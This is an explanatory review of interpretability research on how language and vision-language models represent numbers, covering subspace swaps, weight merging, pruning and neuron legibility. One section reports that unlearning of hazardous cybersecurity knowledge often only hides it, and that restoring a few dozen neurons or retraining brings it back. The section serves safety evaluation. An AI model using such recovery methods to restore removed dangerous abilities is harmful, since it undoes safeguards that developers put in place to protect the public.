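The vectors for an image come to resemble those for the matching text only in later layers, so the researchers tried to improve the models by copying the image vectors from later layers back into earlier ones, a technique called back-patching. This raised accuracy on image prompts by 4.6 points on average, closing 32% of the gap with text prompts. Back-patching text prompts usually helped less.

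### Changing the number inside the model

A more direct test is to change the number that the model is about to write. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues did this in *Beyond the Readout* (2026) with Gemma4-12B, a vision-language model with 48 layers. They tested addition and subtraction, each given as typed text and as an image of black print on a white canvas, for four conditions in total. They used only calculations that had results between 0 and 99 and that the model solved correctly.

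They studied the residual stream after layer 43, at the last position before the answer. The vector there has 3,840 coordinates. For each condition, they trained a subspace of 22 directions while leaving the model's own weights unchanged. The aim of the training was that exchanging a prompt's coordinates in this subspace for those of another prompt would also exchange the answer. The exchange follows this formula:

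$$h_b' = h_b + R\,(R^\top h_d - R^\top h_b)$$

The vector $h_b$ comes from the base prompt and $h_d$ from a donor prompt with a different answer. The columns of $R$ are the 22 directions, so $R^\top h$ gives the coordinates of $h$ along them. The formula replaces these coordinates of $h_b$ with those of $h_d$ and leaves the rest of $h_b$ unchanged.

Suppose the residual stream had only two coordinates and $R$ was the horizontal axis. If the base vector is (31, 4) and the donor vector is (52, 9), the difference along the horizontal axis is 21. The new vector is (31 + 21, 4), or (52, 4). The number has changed from 31 to 52, and the second coordinate, which might hold something unrelated, is still 4.

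With the 22 directions trained for each condition, the model wrote the donor's complete answer in 83% of tests for text addition, 86% for text subtraction, 75% for image addition and 69% for image subtraction. So a fairly small subspace controls most answers, but each direction in it can mix the outputs of many neurons.

### Same geometry, different directions

If the model stored numbers in the same way for text and images, the directions trained on text should work equally well on images. Juan and colleagues tested this by using the text directions to exchange coordinates between two image prompts, and the image directions to exchange them between two text prompts. They report the effect as a recovery score, on which 0% is the effect of random directions and 100% is the effect of directions trained on the same form as the prompts. For example, suppose random directions never change the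 answer, directions trained on the same form change it in 75% of tests, and directions trained on the other form change it in 40%. The recovery is then 40/75, or 53%.

For the same operation, direct reuse across text and images recovered 53.2% on average. The researchers then allowed a transformation between the two subspaces, which they fitted on some calculations and tested on others:

| Method | Text to image, addition | Text to image, subtraction | Image to text, addition | Image to text, subtraction | Average |
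|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reuse | 30.3% | 53.4% | 59.9% | 69.2% | 53.2% |
| Rotation | 53.1% | 81.1% | 70.4% | 82.8% | 71.8% |
| Rotation and rescaling | 79.1% | 98.3% | 95.0% | 93.2% | 91.4% |
| Any linear map | 88.9% | 99.3% | 100.1% | 97.0% | 96.3% |

A two-dimensional example shows how direct reuse can partly fail while a rotation with rescaling succeeds. Suppose that for text, the model stores the number $n$ at the point $(n, 0)$, so the numbers lie along the horizontal axis. For images, it stores $n$ at $(0.5n, 0.5n)$, so they lie along a diagonal. The two lines differ in direction and in the distance between neighboring numbers, but both keep the numbers in order and evenly spaced, which is what "same geometry" means here.

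For example, an image prompt with the answer 20 is at (10, 10), and a donor with the answer 30 is at (15, 15). Direct reuse swaps only the horizontal coordinate, because that is the direction trained on text, and gives (15, 10). The nearest point on the diagonal is (12.5, 12.5), which stands for 25, so the edit moves the number only halfway from 20 to 30.

The alternative is to start from the step between 20 and 30 in text, which is (10, 0). Rotating it 45 degrees and shrinking it to 71% of its length gives (5, 5). Adding this to (10, 10) gives (15, 15), which stands for 30.

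The 53.2% and 91.4% therefore come from two different operations. Direct reuse tests whether the text directions contain the number when the input is an image. The second test takes a step between two numbers in text, transforms it and applies it along the directions trained on images. A high score on this test means that steps between numbers correspond closely across text and images, not that the text directions suit images any better.

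Some rotation would be necessary even if the two subspaces were identical, because the axes learned within each are arbitrary. The recovery of only 0.6% from rescaling without rotation is therefore unsurprising. The unrestricted linear map in the last row of the table is a more informative comparison. It could stretch each direction by a different amount, but this raised the recovery only from 91.4% to 96.3%.

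Training may also find somewhat different directions each time, which could explain part of the loss in direct reuse, but probably not all of it. Reuse between addition and subtraction within one form is subject to the same variation, yet it recovered 77.3%. Changing from text to images thus affects the directions more than changing the operation does.

The maps can also be chained with little loss. To get from text addition to image subtraction, for example, the researchers could fit one map directly or chain a map from text to image with one from addition to subtraction. Over all such pairs, the direct maps recovered 80.7% and the chained maps 79.9%.

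Juan and colleagues report that numerical steps are smaller in images, at about 0.65 of their length in text. That estimate is probably slightly too low. The fitted scales are 0.64 and 0.66 from text to images, and 1.28 and 1.27 in the other direction. If the match were perfect, the second pair would be about 1.54, or 1 divided by 0.65. An imperfect match lowers both scales by the same factor $c$. With $r$ for the true ratio of lengths,

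$$\alpha_{\text{text}\to\text{image}} = r\,c, \qquad \alpha_{\text{image}\to\text{text}} = \frac{c}{r}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_{\text{text}\to\text{image}}}{\alpha_{\text{image}\to\text{text}}}} \approx 0.71$$

Each neuron's output vector is fixed, so if the model represents the number along partly different directions for text and images, the mix of neurons and attention heads that produces it must differ too. This fits the partial overlap that Nikankin and colleagues found at the generation position, although they studied an earlier Gemma model.

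### Directions that hold the next digit

Gemma4-12B writes a number one digit at a time, so just before the answer 52, it only has to predict the 5. The similarity between text and images could therefore come from predicting the same first digit, even if the model has no shared representation of the whole number.

To check this, Juan and colleagues divided each 22-dimensional subspace into nine directions that carry all of its direct influence on the choice of digit and 13 that have none. There are nine because the model scores the ten digits by comparing the residual stream with ten fixed vectors, and the differences between these vectors span nine directions.

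The hidden directions still contain the number. The researchers fitted maps between the conditions on 80 of the 100 possible results and tested them on the other 20. The nearest match was the correct number in 75.5% of cases, against 5% by chance. If the hidden directions held only the second digit, the rate could not exceed about 45%, because several of the 20 numbers share a second digit. Thirteen random directions without direct influence on the digits reached 38.3%, so information about the number extends well beyond the trained subspace.

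Changing the hidden directions alone rarely changes the whole answer, but it affects the digit after the next one to be written. The researchers showed this by combining two donors, for example 52 and 57. When they took the nine output directions from the prompt for 52 and the hidden directions from the prompt for 57, the model wrote 57 in 69.2% of tests and 52 in 3.7%. When both sets of directions came from the prompt for 52, it wrote 52 in 79.9%. The probability of the first digit was about 0.96 in both cases.

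In a further test, they supplied the first digit and looked only at the model's choice of the second, which followed the hidden directions in 77.6% of cases. The edit happened one position earlier, so attention must have carried the information forward. At the new position, the effect of the edit barely pointed towards the correct digit after layer 44 but clearly did after layer 45.

If the two donors differ in both digits, the model tends to combine them. With output directions from 52 and hidden directions from 67, the expected mixture is 57, and the model wrote such mixtures in 51.6% of tests. This confirms that the hidden directions control the second digit, but the evidence that they hold the whole number comes from the matching test.

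The same representation appears without arithmetic. Juan and colleagues asked the model to repeat a number, as in "Repeat this number: 43", and compared the hidden coordinates with those from sums. Using one prompt per number, they matched repeated numbers to sums correctly in 65.1% of cases, slightly more than the 57.9% for matching sums to sums in other conditions. So these directions seem to represent the number the model is about to write, wherever it came from. Calling them mathematical would be misleading, as it would be for the addition neurons that also compute months and hours.

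The researchers repeated part of the study in Ministral-3-14B, a model from another developer, using 32 directions after layer 37 of 40. Their control over the answer was much weaker, and the model wrote the donor's complete answer in only 30% to 40% of tests. Twenty-three of the directions were hidden from the output. The researchers could identify unseen numbers from these 23 directions in 93.4% of cases, compared with 72.3% for random hidden directions.

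When the hidden directions came from a second donor, Ministral output that donor's second digit in 38.9% of cases, up from 5.3%. Its output matched the first donor about as often when both parts came from that donor, so the exchange worked nearly as well as it could, given the weaker overall control. The replication did not test direct reuse between text and images, so the 53.2% and 91.4% come from a single model.

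### Printed numbers and pictured quantities

Juan and colleagues' images contain printed digits, which image encoders do not always treat the same way as a picture of, say, three apples. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested 46 encoders on handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres. Within each type, they paired similar pictures of two and three and subtracted one picture's vector from the other's. If an encoder has a consistent direction for "one more than two", these differences should point the same way.

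Within each type of picture, they did so more than chance would predict in every test. A direction from one type carried over to another in only 46.9% of tests. Encoders trained to match images with captions did better than those trained to label images. In one caption-matching encoder, a SigLIP model, the average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated) was 0.65 to 0.86 within a type and 0.17 to 0.54 across types.

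The language backbone could still combine these separate versions of "three", and an experiment on encoders cannot show whether it does. But it would be premature to extend the results for printed sums to diagrams, charts or groups of objects. The larger circuits for counting are another reason for caution.

### Why the overlap between models looks so much larger

The 74.5% overlap between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B seems hard to square with an overlap of 18% inside a single model. One might expect the opposite, since a model has exactly the same weights whether it gets text or an image, while two related models have drifted apart in training. The studies measured very different things:

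| | Cui and colleagues | Nikankin and colleagues | Juan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared | Two related models on different problems | One model on the same task in two forms | One model on the same sums in two forms |
| Unit | Row or column of a weight matrix | Attention head or neuron at one position | Direction in the residual stream |
| Criterion | Large effect on a layer's output for every input | Effect on the lead of one answer over another | Exchange changes the written answer |
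| Positions | All positions together | Data, query and generation separately | Last position only |
| Size | Set by a threshold | Smallest tested set with over 80% faithfulness | 22 directions |
| Result | 74.5% overlap | 18% overlap | 53.2% recovery directly, 91.4% after rotation and rescaling |

The criterion for selecting units probably matters most, because two criteria can give very different overlaps for the same model and both be correct. Suppose a model has 90 units that are very active on any input, ten that respond to the content of typed problems and another ten that respond to the content of pictured ones. A method that selects units with large effects lists 100 units for each form. The lists have 90 units in common, so the overlap is 90/110, or 82%. A method that compares two prompts with different answers leaves out those 90 units, because their activations hardly change between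 the prompts. It lists ten units for each form, and the overlap is zero.

The positions at which effects are measured also matter. Cui and colleagues' image inputs included text as well as images, and their scores summed effects over all positions, so a unit could be on the image list because of its activity on ordinary text. Nikankin and colleagues found almost no overlap above chance at the image positions, and summing over all positions would hide such a difference.

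The kinds of unit differ as well. Most of the 4,703 shared units are single coordinates of attention keys, whereas Nikankin and colleagues counted a whole attention head as one component and averaged the results for heads with those for neurons. The two lists for the Qwen models are also almost equally long, so they could have overlapped by up to 95%. The maximum possible overlap is far lower for circuits as unequal in size as Gemma's counting circuits.

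Applying Cui and colleagues' rule to one model, with the same sums given as text and as images, would remove most of these differences. Researchers could also score the data, query and generation positions separately. The two studies would agree if the overlap were still around 75% at the query and generation positions but much lower at the data positions. If the overlap were high even at the data positions, the listed units would probably be ones that the model uses for any input.

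## What interpretability would gain from a small shared set

If a small, shared set of neurons held mathematical ability, researchers could copy the ability from one model to another by changing a few weights, remove it by deleting a few neurons, and reuse one explanation of those neurons across models. These uses don't all depend on the same claims. Copying requires units that correspond across models, but the units needn't be specific to mathematics. Deletion requires a set that includes every neuron the ability depends on and none that other abilities need. A reusable explanation requires neurons that can be understood individually.

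### Copying weights on the shared units

Cui and colleagues tried the first use on all five of their pairs. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the vision-language model's weights from the text model's and kept only the $r$ strongest patterns in the difference (a low-rank approximation). They then added a fraction $\beta$ of the result to the vision-language model, but only on the shared units:

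$$\widetilde{W} = W_{\text{VLM}} + \beta\, M_S\big(\Delta^{(r)}\big), \qquad \Delta = W_{\text{text}} - W_{\text{VLM}}$$

$\Delta^{(r)}$ is the simplified difference, and $M_S$ sets every entry outside the shared units to zero. Suppose a matrix has three units with two weights each, and the differences are (4, 2), (2, 1) and (−1, 2). The first two are multiples of (2, 1), the strongest pattern, so with $r = 1$ the differences become (4, 2), (2, 1) and (0, 0). If only the first and third units are shared and $\beta$ is 0.5, the first unit's weights change by (2, 1) and no other weights change.

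The method changes very little of the model. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it changes 4,703 units with 3,584 weights each. That is about 17 million weights, or 0.26% of the weights in the attention and feed-forward layers.

Cui and colleagues report three MathVista scores for each model, labelled "CoT" (written-out reasoning), "Format" and "Solution". The Solution score rose by 2.0 points on average, but almost all of the gain came from two models:

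| Vision-language model | Overlap with text partner | Change in Solution | Change in CoT | Change in Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 68.3% | +4.7 | +2.6 | −3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.5% | +4.6 | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Idefics3-8B | 71.5% | +0.8 | +0.3 | −0.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 48.0% | +0.2 | +0.7 | −0.5 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 71.3% | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| Average | | +2.0 | +1.7 | −1.0 |

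The gains don't follow the overlap. Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL2.5-4B received weights from the same text model and have similar overlaps with it, but Qwen gained 4.7 points and InternVL lost 0.3. InternVL started with the highest Solution score, so the text model's weights may have added little.

Cui and colleagues interpret the lower Format score as a small loss of formatting skill. But the three labels match three prompts in lmms-eval, a common evaluation toolkit, so the scores are probably accuracy on the same questions with different instructions. The unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 68.8 with one prompt and 37.5 with another. The 4.6-point gain with its lowest-scoring prompt could mean that the model handles that prompt better rather than that it is better at mathematics. The average gain over the three prompts and five models is 0.9 points.

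Some of the larger gains on other benchmarks also look like changes in how the models answer. InternVL2.5-4B went from 0% to 18.6% on the harder version of MMMU. Guessing would beat 0% on multiple-choice questions, so the original model must have been giving answers the scoring program couldn't use. Idefics3 rose from 25.9% to 40.5% on ScienceQA, but LLaVA-NeXT, which has a closely related backbone, started at 74.4%.

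### Whether the choice of units matters

The case for a special set depends on whether changing the shared units works better than changing others. Cui and colleagues compared their method with three existing ways of merging models. Linear merging adds a fraction of the whole weight difference. DARE discards a random part of the difference and scales up the rest, and FRANK is another method that needs no training. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

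| Version | CoT | Format | Solution | Average of the three | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.8 | 68.8 | 37.5 | 51.7 | 0.503 |
| Cui and colleagues' method | 53.3 | 68.1 | 42.1 | 54.5 | 0.503 |
| Linear merging | 52.4 | 61.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 0.450 |
| DARE | 49.7 | 65.6 | 43.2 | 52.8 | 0.511 |
| FRANK | 49.4 | 68.3 | 42.7 | 53.5 | 0.493 |

All three competing methods scored higher on Solution, but Cui and colleagues' method had the best average and, unlike linear merging, did not lower performance on MMMU. On InternVL2.5-4B, its three-prompt average was 62.6, the same as linear merging's and slightly below DARE's 62.8.

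The paper describes the rival methods in two ways, so it is unclear what this comparison tests. The experimental setup and the table's caption describe them as other ways to merge the shared neurons, but the theory section defines linear merging as the full update, with no mask. If the rival methods changed only the shared neurons, the table compares ways of changing those neurons and provides no evidence about the choice of neurons. If they changed the whole model, merging without any selection achieved much of the same gain.

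Neither reading includes a control that applies the same low-rank update to an equally large random set of units from the same matrices. DARE comes closest, but it drops individual weights at random, not whole units. A random-unit mask would take little extra work and show whether the shared set contributes anything beyond keeping the change small.

Cui and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the mask, which assumes that the model's loss (its prediction error) is at least as sensitive to changes outside the shared set as to changes inside it. Their ablation suggests the opposite, since zeroing the shared units reduced every score to zero and zeroing random units did not. Small changes may have different effects from zeroing, but none of their experiments supports the assumption.

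The guarantee also fails for small updates, the case it is meant for. In simplified form, the advantage of masking is at least $\tfrac{1}{2}A\beta^2 - B\beta$, where $A$ depends on the sensitivities and $B$ is a small positive error term. When $\beta$ is small enough, the second term outweighs the first, and the bound no longer guarantees any advantage. With $A = 4$ and $B = 0.1$, for example, the bound is positive only if $\beta$ is above 0.05.

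Merging can certainly help without any selection of neurons. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bring Reason to Vision*, merged the whole language backbone of a vision-language model with a text model trained for reasoning. They measured how each model had changed from their common ancestor and added the two changes with weights of 0.9 and 0.1:

$$W_{\text{merged}} = W_{\text{base}} + 0.9\,(W_{\text{VLM}} - W_{\text{base}}) + 0.1\,(W_{\text{reason}} - W_{\text{base}})$$

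Merging LLaVA-NeXT-8B with one of the mathematics models raised its score on MathVista's mathematical questions by 3.5 points but lowered its score on the general questions by 3.0, for a net gain of only 0.6. When Chen and colleagues used the reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the full MathVista score rose by 0.7 points. Cui and colleagues apparently merged the same two models on the shared units only. The score changed by −0.5 to +0.7 points depending on the prompt, so selecting units had no visible advantage for this pair.

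The gains were less consistent for Idefics2-8B, which most of the reasoning models did not help. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because its training had already included a lot of similar text.

They also found that accuracy rose almost in proportion to the length of the answers. On tasks such as geometry and algebra, the merged model's answers grew by more than 250%. Merging may therefore have led the model to write out more steps, which could help even if its arithmetic stayed the same. In their tests of individual layers, perception depended mostly on early layers and mathematical reasoning on middle and late ones. After merging, every layer contributed to reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with a transfer through a compact module.

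The best evidence that selection matters comes from Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can MLLMs Absorb Math Reasoning Abilities from LLMs as Free Lunch?*. They started with a vision-language model that scored 11.3% on MathVerse, a test of math problems with diagrams. Adding all the changes from a mathematics model lowered the score to 9.8%, but adding only selected changes raised it to 13.4%. They selected weight matrices in which the main direction of change was similar in the two models. Merging less of the mathematics model would probably have made the drop smaller, but it isn't clear that this would have raised the score above the original.

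Hu and colleagues say plain merging failed because the mathematics model had changed much more during training, so its changes outweighed those that had taught the other model to use images. Chen and colleagues may have had less trouble because they gave the mathematics model a weight of only 0.1.

All these methods assume that the models were trained from the same starting weights, because otherwise they would add changes to the wrong neurons. Successful merging therefore confirms that neurons keep their roles across related models, but not that separately trained models converge on the same neurons.

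### Deleting an ability

AI developers want to be able to remove dangerous abilities from their models, such as knowing how to attack computer networks. If a small set of neurons held such an ability and little else, deleting those neurons would be a simple safeguard. Mathematics is a good test case because it is easy to check whether a model has lost the ability.

Developers currently try to remove knowledge from a model through further training, called unlearning. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models that were supposed to have lost hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity this way. Most of the methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

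A news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), describes a test of 23 unlearned models on 1,987 questions with four options each. Some models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when they had to choose a letter. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of each answer. Fourteen models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

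Some methods seemed to work like a hidden switch, so that text about cybersecurity disrupted the model's calculations. Others suppressed the answer in the last layers, after the model had apparently worked it out. Several of these did so by amplifying neurons that are active on all kinds of text, usually by a factor of 3 to 50.

In some of these models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought suppressed answers back. Those neurons only controlled whether the knowledge reached the output and did not hold it. Similarly, neurons whose loss stops a model from solving mathematical problems may not hold its mathematical ability.

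Other researchers have found the same weakness in standard tests. In *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) report a Microsoft Research study in which changing the questions and prompting strategically produced different results from the standard tests. The researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

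Pruning weights is more direct than unlearning because it removes part of the model. Christ and colleagues' pruned models solved almost no word problems, but that alone doesn't show that the ability was gone. One could check with a test that Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger applied to unlearned models in 2024. As 凤凰网 describes it, they retrained a model on some of the facts it was supposed to have lost, then tested it on other such facts that it couldn't infer from the first ones. Its accuracy on these returned to 88% of the original level, so the facts must still have been in the model.

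The test has to be changed for mathematics, because practice with some sums teaches a model to do others, whereas learning that Paris is the capital of France doesn't teach it the capital of Peru. A pruned model that recovers after retraining may therefore be learning arithmetic afresh. Researchers would have to compare how many examples it needs with how many a similar model that never learned arithmetic needs. If the pruned model recovers after 100 examples and the other needs 100,000, pruning left most of the ability in place.

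### What backup neurons would do

Even if researchers have a correct list of the neurons that normally do a calculation, switching those neurons off may not remove the model's ability to do it. The model could have backup neurons that contribute little while the main ones work but take over when they fail. Suppose the main neurons give the right answer a lead of 2.0 logits over the next candidate, and the backup neurons add nothing while the main ones are on but 1.5 when they are off. Switching off the main neurons then only reduces the lead to 1.5, and the model still answers correctly.

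An experimenter who tests neurons one at a time in the intact model would leave backup neurons off the list, because switching them off changes nothing. The main neurons would also look less important than they are, because the backups compensate for most of the damage. So a short list or a small drop in accuracy would be weak evidence of how many neurons can support the ability.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives some evidence of redundancy in how models recall facts. It found that models recall facts through several paths, and that many neurons usually had to be changed before a model got a fact wrong. The paths may all be active at once, which would make them parallel routes rather than backups. Arithmetic also has parallel routes, since several heuristics support each answer. Llama still got about a quarter of its sums right with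 the 28 addition neurons from *Arithmetic in the Wild* switched off.

To look for backups, researchers could switch off the first set, rank the remaining neurons again in the damaged model, switch off the new top set, and repeat until the ability is gone. If two rounds were enough, the full set would still be fairly small. If accuracy kept recovering after ten rounds, the first set would be only the most visible part of a much larger system. Each round would also need tests of other abilities, since removing enough neurons destroys every ability.

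### Knowing where to edit

Finding the right neurons may not show where to intervene. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used a form of activation patching to find the layers that mattered when a language model recalled a fact, then edited different layers to change the fact. Editing the layers that patching identified generally worked no better than editing others.

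Researchers had often validated a location by showing that editing it changed the model's behaviour. Hase and colleagues argued that this does not establish whether stronger localization predicts more successful edits, whether the edit has to be made there, or whether editing elsewhere would work better.

Cui and colleagues' weight transfer leaves the same questions open. The gains from the transfer don't increase with the overlap between the models. Merging weights outside the shared set may work about as well, and Cui and colleagues didn't try other sets of units.

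Later pruning experiments give more support for using localization to damage an ability selectively. Suppressing the neurons that *RACE* selected harmed competition mathematics far more than general knowledge, while suppressing a different set of similar size did almost nothing, so the choice of neurons clearly mattered. But breaking an ability is easier than changing it or removing it cleanly, because damage to any necessary step is enough. In the unlearning results, for example, several methods lowered the test score by interfering with the last few layers, while the knowledge remained in earlier ones.

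### Whether a neuron is a meaningful unit

An explanation of a neuron can save work if it applies to more than one model, as it often does for models that share earlier training. Shone and Dunlap's second study compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Fine-tuning had reused functions that the neurons acquired in earlier training, and the comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. This reuse depends on the shared training and doesn't require a special set of mathematical neurons. Explanations are less likely to carry over between separately trained models, since only about 1% to 4% of neurons in Gurnee and colleagues' small models had close counterparts across models.

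Reusing explanations also requires that individual neurons can be explained. For several years most interpretability researchers doubted this, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to apparently unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a 2023 study of a small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In another language model project that year, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

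The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting unrelated concepts overlap. This works if the concepts are rare. Suppose a neuron serves both prime numbers and ballet, and each comes up at one token in 100. If they are independent, they coincide at only one token in 10,000, so the model rarely confuses them. But switching that neuron off would impair the model on both subjects, and a list of "mathematical neurons" would include many that also serve unrelated subjects.

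If superposition is common, researchers first have to separate the concepts that share neurons. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent the model's activations with a much larger set of features, few of which are active at once.

The post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. Suppose concept A adds 1 to each of two neurons, while concept B adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second. Both neurons respond to both concepts, but this isn't superposition, because there are only two concepts for two neurons, and the sum and difference of the activations separate them perfectly. The concepts just don't line up with individual neurons. Mathematical ability could similarly occupy only a few directions and still involve many neurons, as with the number directions in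 Gemma, each of which can mix many neurons.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* supports this view. It found that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than those based on principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. In language models, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* found that early layers represented many features by combinations of neurons in superposition, but middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to one higher-level feature.

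### The argument that neurons are already legible

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had misread the evidence. He had helped discover the circuit that first popularised superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He now thinks the combination of dog neurons was not a hidden car feature, because nothing later in the network uses it. Almost none of the neurons in that image model's last layer were interpretable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, he found at least 99% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

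He explains most of the remaining polysemantic neurons by gradual growth. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think they were unrelated.

In a preliminary audit of the text model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Neurons in recent models can have negative activations, which subtract the neuron's output vector instead of adding it. A neuron with one job when positive and another when negative therefore counts as two clean poles, even though ablation removes both jobs. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and says the percentage depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts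 as one thing.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion published in November, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such models divide each feed-forward layer into groups of neurons called experts, and a router sends each token to a few experts. The paper found that most neurons had a single function or one that clearly dominated, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

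The researchers tested whether short descriptions of the neurons were accurate enough to be useful. Given a neuron's description, a second model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, replacing a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description undid 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. These results are much better than those from 2023, partly because the researchers looked at the neurons' role in circuits as well as the text that activates them.

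Shone and Dunlap's first study supports part of this picture. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. But a neuron can do different things in different texts. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs look unrelated but its output is the same, and an automatic description based on its inputs didn't mention "John".

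This is a reason to describe the neurons in a proposed mathematical set by what they add to the residual stream. A neuron that promotes numbers ending in 7 has the same clear output whether the model is completing a sum or a date, so it is easy to explain but not specific to mathematics.

Legible neurons were also useful in Shone and Dunlap's tests. Selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

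Goodfire's results depend on the text used to test the neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) replies that one purpose of interpretability was to anticipate how models behave in unfamiliar situations. Descriptions that work on ordinary text may miss what a neuron does on other inputs. Arora and colleagues' last-digit neurons are a mild example, since few of the automatic descriptions of these neurons mention addition.

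### How many neurons ordinary text needs

Tigges and colleagues also report that neurons are functionally sparse. When they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each token's chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the loss rose by only 2.9%. If the loss started at 2.0, for example, that increase would raise perplexity from about 7.4 to 7.8.

To see whether this holds for other models, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The pseudonymous team fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and counted how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In all four families of dense models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

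| Family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed to explain a prediction fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The number needed therefore rose despite the lower percentage, and fully explaining one of the largest model's predictions would mean accounting for 286,000 neurons.

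The team also recalculated the figure for Goodfire's model. Tigges and colleagues had left one always-active expert untouched. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, not 7.8%. If all the active neurons are ranked together, 12% are enough to stay within the limit, so the model is still sparse, though less so than the original figure suggests.

Different tokens may need different neurons, so a model that needs a small share of its neurons for each token may still need most of them overall. Suppose each token needs a random 20% of neurons. After 20 tokens, only $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%, would never have been needed, and practically none would have been needed every time. The size of a "mathematical set" therefore depends on whether researchers count the neurons needed for one token, for at least one problem or for every problem.

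These results make the discovery of a small set of mathematical neurons weaker evidence that the set is special. Suppose someone puts the chance that a model has a dedicated mathematical module at 30%, and expects every model with such a module to have a small set of important neurons. If 90% of models without a module would also have a small set, finding one should raise the estimate only to about 32%. If only 10% would, finding one should raise the estimate to 81%. Ordinary tasks often depend on small sets too, such as the roughly 200 neurons that determine whether a verb is singular or plural, so the true figure is probably closer to 90% than to 10%.

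These counts can't be compared directly with those from the arithmetic studies. The largest Granite model needs 170,000 neurons per token, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed only 3,200 for addition in Llama 3 8B, a model of similar size. But the Granite test removes neurons throughout the model and requires good predictions over ordinary text, while the Llama test covers only the last 16 layers and the answers to sums.

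To compare arithmetic fairly with other tasks, researchers could test one model on sums, dates, recipes and simple grammar, all with one-token answers, and count how many neurons each task needs to keep the same share of the intact model's accuracy. If sums needed 500 neurons and the other tasks needed 5,000 to 10,000, arithmetic would be unusually compact. If they all needed about 500, the small size of the arithmetic set would reflect how the model works in general.
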